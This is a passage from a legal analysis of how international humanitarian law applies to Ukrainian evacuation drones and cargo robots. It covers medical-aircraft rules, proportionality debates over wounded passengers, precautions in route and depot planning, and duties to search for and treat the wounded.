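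Even with a medical assignment, the drone had limited protection. It probably took off from the contact zone, and the army was shelling drone operators to clear the way, so it was evidently not relying on an agreement with them. The drone therefore flew at its own risk, although Russian troops would have had to spare it once they recognised it as medical. A man hanging in a harness would have suggested a medical flight, but a healthy soldier would look much the same as a wounded one from a distance. If any of the route crossed Russian-held ground, the drone would have needed Russia's agreement to be protected there.

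The commanders knew where Vlasenko was, so the ban on searching was not a problem. But without Russian agreement, they could not have used a medical drone with a heat camera to search the ruins for other survivors.

The escorts and the strikes do not seem to have broken the rules either. Other machines carried out the attacks, and they did so to protect the flight. Commanders would have broken the rules if they had sent up the medical drone as bait to make Russian operators reveal their positions to the artillery, because Article 28 forbids using a medical aircraft to try to gain a military advantage.

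Stargate, another Ukrainian drone system, evacuated two seriously wounded soldiers within a week, according to h.ua's *Евакуаційні безпілотники в Україні* (2026), a digest of Ukrainian reports. Its AI navigation system helped it keep flying when Russian jamming blocked satellite signals. If that system matches camera images to a map, as many do, the camera is allowed as long as navigation is its only purpose. The regiment that flies Stargate plans to set up an air-ambulance section in its medical company, which would make it much easier to show who had assigned the drone to medical work.

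### Data limits, cargo locks and inspection

Ukraine's defence ministry wants evacuation drones to carry 130 kilograms at least 15 kilometres and to have at least three alternative types of communication link, h.ua reports. International humanitarian law adds other kinds of requirements.

For a ground robot, the video should go only to its medical operators, over a channel that artillery units cannot access. The system should log every export and delete recordings after a fixed period unless engineers need them to investigate an accident. A drone needs stricter limits because it is forbidden even to collect intelligence. Whoever converts a bomber drone for medical flights must remove the bomb release, and should also remove the bomb-aiming camera unless the drone needs it to navigate and uses it for nothing else.

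A cargo lock could keep the bed or container closed during a medical assignment until an authorised person has checked the load. Scales could detect unexpected weight, but they cannot distinguish bandages from grenades, so somebody still has to look. The robot also needs a compartment to carry a casualty's rifle out of reach.

When enemy soldiers order a ground robot to halt, an inspection mode would stop it, connect the soldiers to its operator and let them open the cargo area. The mode should also display a contact for the medical service so the enemy knows where to send a warning. It must switch off any defensive system, because neither inspection nor capture justifies resistance.

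Landing a drone for inspection is more complicated. *Ukrainian hexacopter drone executes world-first aerial medevac* (Szondy, 2026) describes a drone that carries its patient in a sling on a winch, so it could land on the patient if it came straight down. It would have to lower the patient first, then land to one side. The programmer must also decide which orders to land the drone should obey. It may ignore an enemy order over ground that its own side controls, but it must comply over disputed ground. The map of who controls what may be hours out of date, and if the operator cannot tell which side controls the ground, the drone should land when ordered.

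## Proportionality: what is weighed when the machine is not the attacker

A robot that carries casualties but has no medical assignment is an ordinary military vehicle, and the enemy may attack it. Proportionality limits the harm the attacker may do to nearby civilians, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers wounded soldiers on board. A designer might also want to apply the rule to the harm the robot itself causes as it travels, although states wrote it for attacks.

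### The test

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I bans attacks expected to cause incidental civilian deaths or injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57(2)(a)(iii) repeats this formula and requires those who plan or decide on attacks to refrain from launching one that fails the test. If it becomes apparent only later that an attack fails the test, Article 57(2)(b) requires them to cancel or suspend it.

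"Incidental" harm is harm the attacker does not aim at. Aiming at civilians is unlawful however great the advantage. The article refers to "expected" harm and "anticipated" advantage, so a court may not judge attackers with hindsight. A vague hope of shortening the war does not count, because the advantage must be perceptible and follow from the attack itself.

The Protocol does not define "excessive". Gisel's report on a 2016 expert meeting in Quebec, *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, includes one participant's account of how the word was chosen. States wanted an alternative to "proportionate", the Dutch lawyer Frits Kalshoven suggested "excessive", and they accepted it without much discussion. The International Criminal Court can convict a person only if the harm was "clearly" excessive, but this stricter test for conviction does not change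 the rule for armies.

Proportionality in self-defence is a different test, which requires a state to keep its force proportionate to the armed attack it is trying to stop. A state that answers a border raid by conquering its neighbour fails it even if no civilian is hurt. The IHL rule concerns individual attacks, not the war as a whole. It also does not protect the target itself, as JINSA's *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality* points out. An attacker may drop a very large bomb on one small supply robot if no civilians or civilian property are near it.

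The test is also narrower than proportionality in ordinary ethics, where a person might weigh the justice of the cause, the lives an action saves and the deaths of enemy conscripts. In IHL, an aggressor's military advantage counts the same as a defender's. The deaths of enemy soldiers who are lawful targets count as part of that advantage, not as harm.

### The robot as a target

If a robot loaded with mortar shells stops beside an occupied house, an attacker must weigh the expected harm to the family and the house against the advantage of destroying the robot and its load. Military manuals mostly give easier examples. Among those Gisel collects, Belgian training material treats bombing an isolated fuel tanker in the middle of a densely populated city as disproportionate, while a Canadian manual accepts an air strike on an ammunition dump when a farmer is ploughing the next field. The robot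 beside the house falls between these two cases.

The military advantage of destroying a robot depends on the circumstances. It is far greater when the robot is the only one that can still reach an encircled garrison than when it is one of forty on an open road.

Destroying a robot also offers less military advantage than destroying a crewed army truck with the same load, because no driver or guards are killed. The law therefore permits less harm to bystanders in an attack on the robot. Replacing drivers with robots slightly improves the legal protection of people who live along the road, at least against an enemy who follows the law.

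### Whether wounded soldiers and medics count

Attackers may not target wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting or military medics doing their job. The dispute is about an attacker who aims at something else but expects to kill them as well. The Protocol's test mentions only civilians, and wounded soldiers are not civilians. *Wounded Combatants, Military Medical Personnel, and the Dilemma of Collateral Risk* (Corn and Culliver, 2017) describes the wounded as combatants under a temporary "cloak of protection".

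The ICRC's 2016 commentary on the First Geneva Convention nevertheless includes both groups, on the reasoning that if the law shields civilians from excessive incidental harm, it must do at least as much for people it specially protects. Some military practice supports this. Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* cites manuals from Australia, Canada and New Zealand that refer to "protected persons" in general, and a 2009 US method for estimating collateral damage that expressly counts medics, chaplains, prisoners and the wounded.

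Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor, considers the ICRC's view unworkable. In *Transatlantic Workshop on International Law and Armed Conflict*, he imagines a commander who has just beaten back an attack. The enemy is withdrawing under covering fire and loading its wounded onto combat vehicles, as armies commonly do. The vehicles are lawful targets, aircraft are ready to strike them, and the commander expects the enemy to regroup and attack again. Under the ICRC's view, the commander must first decide whether the expected harm to the wounded would be excessive. Commanders would have to make the same judgment after the first salvo of almost any battle, since some of the enemy will by then be wounded. Corn adds that soldiers, unlike civilians, accept the risks of combat.

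Corn says attackers should still take feasible precautions to protect the wounded, such as warning the enemy, choosing a different weapon or waiting until the vehicle has delivered its casualties. Article 57 gives this view some support, because its duty to verify targets mentions "special protection" while its proportionality clause mentions only civilians. A commander in close combat could rarely pause safely, and Corn's view would not require it.

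The US manual moved to roughly this position. The 2015 edition said that wounded combatants "need not be considered as incidental harm in assessing proportionality", because it deemed them to have accepted the risk. The December 2016 revision still generally left them out of the weighing but required feasible precautions to protect them. Corn welcomed the change. Just Security called it an "odd halfway measure" and objected that the manual cited no authority for applying the precautions rule to these people but not the proportionality rule. The next revision, which the Department of Defense announced in 2023, concentrated on how commanders identify lawful targets.

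Sari and Tinkler take a third position in *Collateral Damage and the Enemy*. They agree with Corn that the Protocol's test covers only civilians, but they find a separate limit in the ban on unnecessary destruction and the duty to respect and protect the wounded. Under that limit, the harm to protected soldiers must be proportionate to the military benefit. For simplicity, they suggest that armies use the same wording for both rules. An attacker might give less weight to people whose own part in the fighting exposed them to the danger.

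Sari and Tinkler also answer the complaint about the first salvo. An attacker who fires again must already reconsider the danger to civilians, even when trying to keep up momentum. The extra duty arises only when someone is visibly out of the fight. Reason to believe that a soldier has been hit is not enough, and during active fighting a wound protects soldiers outside medical facilities only if it leaves them unable to defend themselves. Sari and Tinkler add that leaving the wounded out of the proportionality rule has an awkward consequence. The rule limits incidental harm but also recognises that some is lawful. If no such rule covers the wounded, a lawyer could argue that an attacker may not harm them at all.

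### A supply robot with two casualties

Suppose a Russian drone pilot watches a Ukrainian supply robot leave a trench with two bandaged soldiers strapped to its bed. The robot has no emblem and no medical assignment, and it will carry shells again that night. No civilians are nearby.

| View | Do the casualties count in the weighing? | What the pilot must do |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary, 2016 | Yes | Take feasible precautions, and hold fire if two deaths would be excessive |
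| US manual, 2015 | No | Avoid aiming at the casualties |
| Corn, and the US manual from December 2016 | No | Take feasible precautions, such as waiting until the robot has delivered them |
| Sari and Tinkler | Yes, under a separate rule and perhaps at a lower weight | Take feasible precautions, and hold fire if two deaths would be excessive |

If the pilot can follow the robot and strike after soldiers have unloaded the casualties, every view except the 2015 manual's leads to the same result. The disagreement matters when waiting would mean losing the target, for example because the drone's battery is running out.

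Sari and Tinkler consider a similar case, in which a pick-up truck with a machine gun collects a wounded fighter, and conclude that an air strike would be lawful even if the wounded man counted as much as a civilian. But that truck had fired on friendly troops earlier the same day, and the strike would also kill the two fighters operating it. The supply robot has no gun or crew, and on this trip it carries no ammunition. The military advantage of striking it would be one fewer robot on the road that night. Two deaths look excessive in relation to that advantage, though a commander whose troops are under fire from the guns the robot supplies might disagree.

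According to Just Security, the dispute probably has little practical effect, because commanders would rarely order a strike in which the expected harm to medics or the wounded was excessive. Uncrewed supply vehicles may be an exception, since each one is worth so little as a target.

The casualties should count in the proportionality assessment, although the wording of the Protocol favours Corn and customary law is unsettled. Corn's strongest example is a commander in close combat who has no time to think, but a pilot who has watched two men being strapped to a robot has had some time. The feasibility standard also already allows for real haste. The argument that soldiers accept risk is weaker here too, because these two accepted the dangers of fighting but can no longer fight or get off the robot.

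The dispute doesn't matter if the passengers are civilians, like those the K-2 brigade's ammunition robot went to collect in September 2026, because harm to civilians is weighed under every view. The same is true of two people under blankets if the pilot doubts whether they are soldiers, because Article 50(1) requires that they be presumed civilians. If the pilot has no reason to think that anyone is on board, there is no expected harm to weigh, and none of the views protects the passengers. A Ukrainian crew that covers its casualties to hide them may therefore be giving up legal protection.

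The same question arises for a medic riding with the patients. Sari and Tinkler see a case for giving medics more weight than the wounded, because killing a medic may also deprive others of care. One expert in Quebec suggested that medical personnel might be given more weight than other civilians, but most of the other experts were sceptical.

### Harm that the robot causes

A supply robot can also do harm without anyone attacking it. It might run over a cyclist, break down on the only bridge into a village, or transmit so strongly that nearby phones stop working. As written, the proportionality test applies only to attacks, so it covers none of these harms. The army still has a separate duty of constant care toward civilians.

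The test would also miss much of the harm. It covers death, injury and damage to objects. If the broken-down robot stops farmers from getting their milk to market, they lose money, and the Quebec meeting treated economic loss as controversial even when an attack causes it. If the robot's transmissions block an emergency call and someone dies, the death could count, but lawyers would argue about whether the army should have expected it.

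The proportionality rule weighs expected civilian harm only against military advantage, which fits an evacuation robot badly because the purpose of its trip is to save a life. A planner could count the patient as a soldier who may return to duty, but then a man with a broken wrist would justify more risk to pedestrians than a man who has lost both legs. No medical service should accept that ranking. Ordinary ethical proportionality suits evacuation better because it can weigh one life against another directly.

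### Whether a designer should borrow the rule

Borrowing the proportionality test still has some merit. A robot forbidden to put anyone at any risk could not leave the depot, so its designers have to accept some trade-off. Officers already learn to compare expected harm with expected benefit, and doing so before a delivery would oblige someone to say why the trip was worth making. Sending a robot through a crowded market to deliver office chairs would be a bad idea even if it passed every check on its brakes and speed.

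The serious objection is that proportionality permits harm as well as limiting it. Civilian deaths in an attack are lawful if they are not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage and the attacker has respected the other rules. If engineers put that comparison into a truck's driving software, the truck might keep going despite a real chance of hitting a pedestrian because its shells were needed urgently, whereas a safety standard could require it to brake regardless of its cargo. Pedestrians would be less safe around an army truck with this software than around a civilian van, and the army could cite humanitarian law as the source of the rule.

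The best reply is that the objection omits one of the law's two conditions. According to the foreword to Gisel's report, incidental civilian harm is lawful only if the attacker has taken all feasible precautions and the expected harm is not excessive. Braking is a precaution, so if the truck could have stopped, the value of its cargo would not excuse the collision. A designer who adopts the law's comparison of harm and advantage must therefore also adopt its requirement to take precautions.

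This reply is good but incomplete, because "feasible" depends partly on military circumstances. A unit under fire could say that slowing down near a school was not feasible. Engineers should therefore first set fixed safety limits that apply however urgent the cargo is. They should then use proportionality only to cancel trips that meet those limits, so that it can only make the robot more cautious. If a commander wants to exceed a limit, perhaps to save a dying casualty, a named person should make that decision and answer for it.

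American targeting staff assess proportionality after they have settled the precautions. Some of the Quebec experts worried that this order could lead people to assume an attack was proportionate merely because they had taken every precaution. An operator who sees a screen full of passed safety checks could make the same mistake about the office chairs.

### No exchange rate

A designer who wants software to make the comparison needs a number that the law does not supply. Suppose a robot can take ammunition through a village or around it, and the village road is one hour faster. The risk of killing a pedestrian is 2 in 1,000 on the village road and 1 in 10,000 on the detour. These figures are invented, but the calculation would be the same with real ones.

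The village road adds 0.0019 expected deaths per trip and saves one hour, or about one extra death for every 526 hours saved. A program will choose the village road if it is set to treat a death as equal to 400 hours of delay, and the detour if the figure is 600. Articles 51 and 57 do not specify which figure is right, or whether an hour is worth the same on a quiet day as before an assault.

Experts cannot say how many civilian deaths an attack can justify either. *Unreliable protection* (2020), by Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues, tested whether they agree. According to CFHU, a Canadian organisation that supports the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, the researchers put two wartime scenarios to 289 academics from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the US public. Neither the academics nor the officers came reasonably close to agreement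 among themselves. Sulitzeanu-Kenan had hoped experts would reveal the coefficient linking military value to permitted deaths, but concluded that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, argues that this disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance. One of the experts in Quebec described an attack that would kill the leader of Islamic State, two junior commanders and around 15 civilians, and saw no clear answer. But most of the group thought the law could still work, because commanders share a sense of its outer limits even when they disagree about cases inside them. This is a fair defence of a rule for people, but it is less help to a programmer who has to choose between 400 and 600.

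Some armed forces do set a number of expected civilian deaths above which a more senior officer must approve an attack. In recent conflicts that number has fallen from double digits to single digits, and sometimes to zero. But it only determines who makes the decision, and an attack on either side of it can be lawful or disproportionate.

Even the weight of a single life is in dispute. Several of the Quebec experts held that every civilian life counts the same. Provost and Wijenayake, in *Collateral kids*, argue that attackers must give more weight to harm to a child than to harm to an adult. If the village road passes a school, a designer who agreed with them would need a separate, higher weight for harm to children.

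Repetition makes the problem worse. Commanders normally assess proportionality one attack at a time, and a 2 in 1,000 risk of killing someone may look tolerable for one urgent delivery. Ukraine's robots now complete more than 30,000 missions a month, and at that risk they would kill about 60 people a month. The law on attacks is unclear about such totals. In 2000, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested that repeated attacks of doubtful legality might be unlawful because of their cumulative effect. A committee reviewing NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia answered that lawful attacks do not become a crime just because there are many of them. A route planner makes the same choice thousands of times, so its designers need a limit on deaths across the whole fleet as well as a test for each trip.

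## Precaution: constant care, feasible steps and the choice of route

An attack breaks the proportionality rule only if the expected civilian harm is excessive, but precaution applies to smaller harms too. If an army can avoid harming one pedestrian by sending a supply robot out an hour later, and nobody needs the load before evening, it should wait.

Additional Protocol I contains three duties of precaution: the precautions in attack in Article 57(2), the constant care that Article 57(1) requires in all military operations, and the precautions in Article 58 against the effects of enemy attacks. Under Article 58, an army that stores shells must, as far as feasible, keep the store away from homes because the enemy may strike it.

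Article 57(2) covers attacks, so it barely applies to a supply robot, which attacks nobody. The robot still endangers civilians in two ways. It drives among them, so the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) applies. It is also a lawful target that draws fire to wherever it drives, waits and charges, so Article 58 applies too.

Article 58 has three parts, which the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Principle of precautions*, an online legal guide, sets out almost in full. To the maximum extent feasible, a party must try to move civilians under its control away from military objectives, avoid locating those objectives within or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions to protect civilians under its control. Quéguiner applies the second part to troops and supplies on the move, which should keep away from populated areas or, if they cannot, pass through quickly and in a way that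 creates the least risk. On that reading, the second part would also cover a robot that drives through a village without stopping. If that stretches the word "locating" too far, the third part is open-ended enough to give the same result.

### Whether constant care is a duty or an aim

Some lawyers doubt that constant care adds much to the other rules. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care*, by Asaf Lubin, quotes the law professor Michael Schmitt, who considers it an open question whether Article 57(1) reflects customary law and finds its meaning uncertain in concrete situations. The drafting history supports this caution, since the ICRC's commentary calls the wording the "fruit of laborious compromise". Article 57(1) names no particular step to take or harm to avoid.

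Lubin also worries that the duty is vague but concludes that it is binding. The Yugoslavia tribunal observed in its Kupreškić judgment that no state, including those that had not ratified the Protocol, appeared to contest the duty. The Protocol's text also uses the word "shall".

Someone can break the duty of constant care without breaking a rule on attacks. In Lubin's example, an occupying army collects residents' personal data and neglects basic cybersecurity, and a foreseeable leak harms the residents. An officer would also break the duty by sending a robot past a school gate at one o'clock, knowing that school lets out then and that the robot's load of batteries could wait until night. The officer has failed to take care even if every child gets home safely, because the duty concerns conduct, not results.

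Constant care is a real obligation, but it mostly governs how people make decisions. They must find out which civilians could be harmed, consider that danger, and take whatever precautions are feasible. The Cyber Law Toolkit adds that a greater risk to civilians calls for more care.

The duty also covers harms that the proportionality test leaves out. In a paper for Chatham House, Gillard interprets "sparing" civilians as protecting them from more than death, injury and damage to property. For example, military vehicles near a clinic can deter wounded enemy fighters from seeking treatment there, and blocked roads can keep patients and supplies out. On this reading, the duty also applies when a broken-down robot cuts farmers off from their market.

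Lubin would extend the duty to privacy, which matters for machines that film every street they use. The Protocol's text gives this less support. Lubin relies partly on the word "dangers" in Article 58 and on a UN resolution about sparing civilians from the "ravages of war", and neither was written with data in mind. But deleting footage of people's gardens once nobody needs it takes little effort, so a careful army would do it even while the legal question is unsettled.

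*Improving Compliance with International Humanitarian Law in an Era of Maneuver War* (Corn and Smotherman, 2025) proposes teaching junior officers an expanded version of constant care in place of the vaguer principle of humanity, on the grounds that it would be easier to use in the split-second decisions of ground combat. That may well be true for an officer who can see a queue outside a bakery and wait. But a route-planning system will not account for the queue unless someone has given it data on where people gather and specified how it should respond.

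### What counts as feasible

States have defined "feasible" in treaties on mines and incendiary weapons as "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Quéguiner recounts that when Britain signed the Protocol, its statement on the meaning of "feasible" referred to circumstances relevant to the success of military operations. Critics feared that this would let armies put military interests first, and Britain added humanitarian considerations when it ratified.

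Danger to an army's own troops is a legitimate military consideration, though it does not automatically outweigh danger to civilians. The driver of a truck under drone attack can reasonably say that stopping for a family to cross was not feasible. The operator of a cargo robot, however, is in a dugout kilometres away and risks only the machine and its load. Steps that would be too dangerous with a driver on board, such as waiting, reversing or taking an exposed track, therefore become feasible. The operator can still say they were not feasible only if soldiers urgently need the load or someone is riding on the robot.

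Lawyers disagree about whether financial cost counts in deciding which precautions are feasible. The 2015 US manual lists it among the relevant circumstances. Other lawyers find no legal basis for this, but accept that a commander may save scarce equipment for when it will be more useful. The two positions are hard to distinguish in practice, because a unit that loses three robots may have none left for the next day.

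The duty to take feasible precautions allows for honest mistakes. A crew that never looks breaks the law, but one that checks its map, watches its video and still hits a cyclist hidden behind a wall has not necessarily done so.

### Three routes to one position

Suppose a robot must take a load to a forward position and has three routes to choose from. In this example, which uses invented figures, any attack destroys the robot, and each civilian within reach of the blast has a 10 percent chance of being killed or seriously injured. The expected number of civilian casualties per trip is then the chance of an attack times the number of civilians within reach times 0.1.

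| Route | Delay | Chance of attack | Civilians within reach | Expected casualties per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market street | None | 1% | 20 | 20 |
| Back lane | 10 minutes | 5% | 6 | 30 |
| Field track | 45 minutes | 15% | 0.2 on average | 3 |

A real planner would also count injuries from collisions, which are also most likely in the market street. If collisions injured more than 10 extra people there per 1,000 trips, the street would be worse than the lane.

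The market street is the fastest route, loses the fewest robots and appears to harm fewer people than the lane. Whether the army may use it depends on why so few attacks happen there. If enemy pilots hold their fire because of the shoppers, and the army chooses the street for that reason, it is using civilians as a shield. Article 51(7) forbids this absolutely, so the army cannot argue that the other routes were infeasible. A program that only minimised expected casualties could therefore break the law by choosing the street over the lane.

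If attacks are rare because the army has hung anti-drone nets over the street, that objection no longer applies. The lane is then slower than the street, and using it means losing more robots and harming more civilians. The army has no military or humanitarian reason to choose it, and the duty of constant care rules it out.

The 45-minute delay on the field track is no reason to avoid it when nobody needs the load until evening. But the army would lose more robots there, 150 in 1,000 trips against 50 on the lane. If a robot costs $20,000, the army would spend an extra $2 million to avoid 27 casualties, or about $74,000 for each. A lawyer who excludes money from feasibility would require the track as long as the army has enough robots. A lawyer who follows the US manual would consider the cost, but the manual gives no price at which a precaution stops being feasible.

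The choice is hardest when the load is ammunition for soldiers under assault. If they could lose their position because of a 45-minute delay, one commander might choose the lane and another the track, and both could be acting lawfully.

A good planner would also consider options beyond the three routes it was given. Suppose the robot used the market street at three in the morning, when on average one person is within reach. Without the crowd, the chance of attack might rise to 10 percent, but the expected casualties would fall to 10 per 1,000 trips. A program that only compares routes for a fixed departure time cannot find this option.

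The law doesn't fully specify how to choose between routes, so a commander has to supply the missing criteria before software can choose. The least arbitrary way is to start with the military need. The commander sets how late the load may arrive, the lowest acceptable chance that it arrives at all, and the highest acceptable number of expected casualties. The software discards every route that fails any of these limits and picks the remaining one that endangers the fewest civilians. This method doesn't require anyone to state how many hours of delay equal one death.

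The software also needs an instruction that stops it from learning to favor routes where the presence of civilians deters attack. One way is to estimate the chance of attack as though no civilians were present. If that chance is 10 percent for the market street, the calculation gives 200 casualties per 1,000 trips instead of 20. This is a deliberate overestimate, and it is stricter than the law when the crowd plays no part in the army's choice of route.

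If there are no nets, and the commander allows at most 50 expected casualties per 1,000 trips and requires an 80 percent chance of arrival, the software cannot use the market street. It sends the robot along the field track if there is an hour to spare, and along the lane if there are 20 minutes. With only five minutes to spare, no route is left and the software must refer the decision to a person.

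The Protocol prescribes no such procedure, and this one has weaknesses. A load with 40 minutes to spare goes down the lane, even though the track would make it only five minutes late and be ten times safer for civilians. An officer would radio the position and ask whether five minutes mattered, so the software should show routes that narrowly miss the deadline instead of discarding them. Units may also learn to mark every request urgent, which would send every robot down the lane. Finally, the count of people within reach goes out of date, so the commander must set a limit on how old the data may be. A lane with twenty shoppers at noon on Tuesday may have two hundred on market day.

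### Depots, charging points and parking

A robot's waiting place can matter more than its route. If a robot takes five minutes to pass a row of houses, parking beside them for a ten-hour night exposes the residents for as long as 120 passes. A planning program that scores only journeys will leave out this exposure. Its designers could easily cause the problem by sending idle robots to the nearest power supply, which in the countryside is usually in a village.

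Article 58 most clearly covers fixed sites. Quéguiner gives the example of a munitions depot in the middle of a residential complex, and a store of robots loaded for the morning is similar. Splitting up the fleet has a military advantage because one strike cannot then destroy all forty robots. But putting one robot in each of forty barns spreads the danger to forty households. The army could disperse them just as well along a tree line or on an abandoned farm, if it can get power there.

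Charging robots can harm a village even without an attack. If a dozen of them overload the local transformer, the clinic may lose its electricity. Gillard treats interference with a medical facility's power as a matter of constant care and expects the party in control of damaged infrastructure to try to repair it as soon as feasible. A battery trailer or a generator at the depot would avoid the problem. Charging at night, when the clinic uses less electricity, would also avoid it.

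Sometimes a force has nowhere to put its equipment except among civilians. Switzerland objected to Article 58 because most of its people live in the valleys where its army would have to fight, and the army had reportedly considered putting command posts in the basements of private houses. Quéguiner thinks it would be difficult to fault the Palestine Liberation Organization for placing heavy weapons next to civilian buildings in besieged West Beirut, because it had practically no alternative. A garrison surrounded in a town could make the same argument about its robots, but it would still have to take the precautions it could, such as keeping loaded robots away from occupied buildings and helping residents reach shelter.

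Each side's duties continue even if the other side ignores its own. If an enemy attacks robots without regard for bystanders, an army has more reason to keep its robots away from houses, because the people there are in greater danger.

### When the radio link fails

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a military system may have to act where communications are denied and faster than a commander can intervene. Jamming makes the loss of communications foreseeable at the front, so a robot's preset response to a lost link is a precaution.

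Stopping, the usual safe response for a machine, protects a pedestrian directly in front of the robot. But a robot full of shells that stops in the back lane also becomes a stationary target beside occupied houses. If it normally passes the houses in five minutes and instead stays for two hours, the residents are exposed for 24 times as long. Driving on blindly is no better, because the robot may hit someone.

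The best response depends on what the robot can detect. If it can reliably recognise people and stop for them, it should continue slowly to a waiting point that its crew chose beforehand to suit the load, away from homes, clinics and the only bridge. If it cannot, it should stop, and the crew should keep it off inhabited streets wherever jamming is likely. The lane may therefore be acceptable for one model and not for another, even though the figures in the table are the same for both.

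### The evacuation from Lyman

In April 2026 a Ukrainian reconnaissance crew saw a 77-year-old woman walking among shell craters near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, on a road exposed to Russian fire. Footage later showed her falling, according to *Ukrainian ground robot evacuates woman, 77, from grey zone* (Batiuk, 2026). The crew sent a ground robot covered with a blanket with "Grandma, get on" written on it, and she got on. *Ukrainian troops rescue grandma from frontline using unmanned robot* (Ho Hip, 2026) reports that the rescue took four hours.

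The woman, Antonina Horuzha, had lived in her house for 53 years before Russian forces destroyed it. Wilkins reports that she told the BBC she had no strength left and thought she would lie down among the trees "and that would be it".

The army created a legal difficulty by putting a civilian on a possible target. Military Times' *Ukraine ramps up ground robot production to spare soldiers* (2026) reports that the same class of robot carries ammunition, and that the unit involved transports ammunition on the same part of the front. Under Article 58, armies are to move civilians away from military objectives. Read literally, that rule counts against seating a civilian on a military robot for a journey under Russian drones.

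The literal reading defeats the article's purpose of reducing the danger to civilians. The right comparison is between the danger to Horuzha on the robot and the danger to her without it. Reconnaissance units had judged an ordinary ground evacuation impossible because there were so many Russian drones overhead. Three other civilians left on foot, with drones escorting them to an armoured vehicle. Walking kept them off a military target, so it would have been the better precaution for Horuzha too if she had been able to walk that far. But she had fallen and was exhausted, on a road where she might be killed anyway. Carrying her on the robot was lawful and the right decision.

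The crew still owed her constant care on the way. They could not carry ammunition on the same trip, and taking her along to protect a load would have meant using her as a shield. They had to consider whether a covered track was safer than the road, and they had to hand her over at the first reasonably safe place. Keeping her in plain view would help a Russian pilot who wanted to obey the law recognise her as a civilian, though it would not stop a pilot who was willing to break it. The drone overhead was a sensible precaution as long as it watched for threats to her. If its operators had also used the flight to find targets for artillery, they would have given the enemy a reason to attack the convoy.

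Horuzha's agreement also mattered. She was already leaving and chose to climb on. Article 58 refers to the ban on forcibly transferring people from occupied territory, and Quéguiner warns that armies could misuse evacuation for other ends. A robot that carries civilians should therefore have a stop button they can reach, so that they can choose to get off.

Planners have more options when they have more warning. In May, four elderly people near Lyman asked soldiers to evacuate them. According to *A unique operation* (2026), a Ukrainian official notice, the four, including a wounded woman, travelled by ground robot and then by boat before reaching hospital. Soldiers who arrange a journey in advance can empty the robot, scout the route and wait for fog, but nobody could reasonably have asked a crew watching a woman fall on an open road to wait.

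Cargo robots should be barred from carrying civilians by default, but a named officer should be able to lift the ban after comparing the passenger's danger on the robot with the danger of each alternative. An absolute ban would be easy to test and right almost every time, but it would have left Horuzha on the road. Software can help the officer by showing recent attacks along the route. It should not refuse a trip merely because the robot is a lawful target, since the robot is a lawful target on every trip.

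### Testing and updates

The Protocol does not mention software testing, and a plain cargo robot probably falls outside the legal review of new weapons. The duty of constant care partly fills this gap. An army that sends a robot into a village without knowing whether it stops for children has not taken constant care, even if the robot stops for every child it meets. Lubin, writing for the Lieber Institute, wants armies to build the duty into the design phase of wartime AI projects, with continuing weapons reviews and human rights impact assessments.

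Test conditions have to resemble those in which the army will use the robot. A machine that recognises adults in daylight on a dry track may miss a child in a snowsuit at dusk. Testers should also cut the radio link at the worst moments, such as when the robot is halfway across a junction, and test the route planner on villages where the safest road for the robot is the most crowded one.

Testing can be slow. If a robot fails to stop for a person once in 1,000 encounters, a hundred trials will usually not reveal the problem. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent trials without a single failure. Ukraine's fleet could collect that many encounters quickly at the front, but only by testing the robots on people using the road.

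After an update, testers must repeat at least the tests whose results it could change, since software that helps the robot see through smoke might make it worse at seeing people in the rain. However, if a new form of jamming is stranding robots every day, soldiers may not be able to wait three weeks for a tested fix. The army could install the update at once on robots that stay on uninhabited tracks, and keep the old version on robots in villages until the tests are complete. It should also be able to restore the old version if the new one causes problems.

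Experience after deployment changes what the duty requires. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia said that if precautions have worked in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures do not necessarily make them inadequate. Quéguiner accepts this but insists that investigators also examine the particular incident, and that the army adjust its precautions if harm is repeated. The first time a robot mistakes a sleeping man for a sandbag, the army may have made an honest mistake. If it happens again a month later with the same software, the army will have to explain why it neither fixed the fault nor kept the robot away from places where people sleep outdoors.

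## Duties to the wounded: search, collection and order of treatment

Proportionality and precaution limit the harm that armed forces do, but an army can take every precaution for civilians and still leave a wounded soldier to die in the field. The duties to the wounded require armed forces to go out and help, which makes these duties the nearest thing in IHL to instructions for an evacuation robot.

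### What the treaties require

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, reproduced by the Centre for International Law, obliges the parties to respect and protect wounded members of the armed forces in all circumstances. Respecting them means not attacking or ill-treating them. The ICRC's online casebook describes protecting them as due diligence in preventing harm from other people, such as looters, or from natural causes. For example, a crew that steers around an unconscious man but tells nobody where he is has respected him without protecting him.

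Under the same article, a party must care for the wounded in its power without adverse distinction by nationality, religion, sex or similar criteria, and only "urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment".

Under Article 15, the parties must at all times, and particularly after an engagement, "without delay, take all possible measures" to search for and collect the wounded. Software can easily omit the duty to search. A dispatch program might rank every evacuation request strictly by medical need and still never send a robot to an enemy casualty, because a wounded Russian in a shell crater cannot send a request to a Ukrainian dispatcher. Someone has to enter the casualties that cameras happen to show, whichever side they belong to. Medical drones may not search disputed ground without the enemy's consent, but a supply robot's crew can report a wounded man they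 see on the way.

Article 10 of *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* covers wounded civilians as well as soldiers. They must receive the care their condition requires "to the fullest extent practicable and with the least possible delay", and nobody may distinguish among them except on medical grounds.

Gillard explains that the duty to provide care is one of means, so what it demands depends on the number of casualties and the resources available, whereas the ban on adverse distinction is absolute. A shortage of robots can therefore excuse an army for leaving someone behind, but not for choosing that person by nationality. In 2003 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission did not hold Eritrea liable for failing to treat captured Ethiopians at the front, taking into account the harsh conditions and the limited medical training and equipment of front-line troops.

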